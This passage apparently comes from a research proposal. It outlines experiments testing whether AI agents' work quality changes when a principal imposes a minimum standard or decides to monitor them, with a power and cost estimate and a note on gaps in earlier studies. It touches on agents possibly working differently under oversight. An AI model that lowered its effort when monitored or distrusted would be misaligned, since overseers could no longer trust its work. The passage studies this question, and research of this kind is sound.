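These experiments would need many runs, because a model's work varies between attempts. If quality scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point difference would take roughly 1,600 runs in each condition, or 4,800 per model across three conditions. At a dollar a run, that would cost about $5,000 per model. A second version could let the principal choose whether to monitor the agent instead of whether to impose a minimum, since people sometimes react differently to the two.

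No one appears to have published such a test by early December 2026, although research on AI agents comes out so quickly that one could have gone unnoticed. Existing experiments each cover part of it. Malenfant measured costly help but did not restrict the agents, and Vaid varied what the principal seemed to accept but not whether she trusted the agents.
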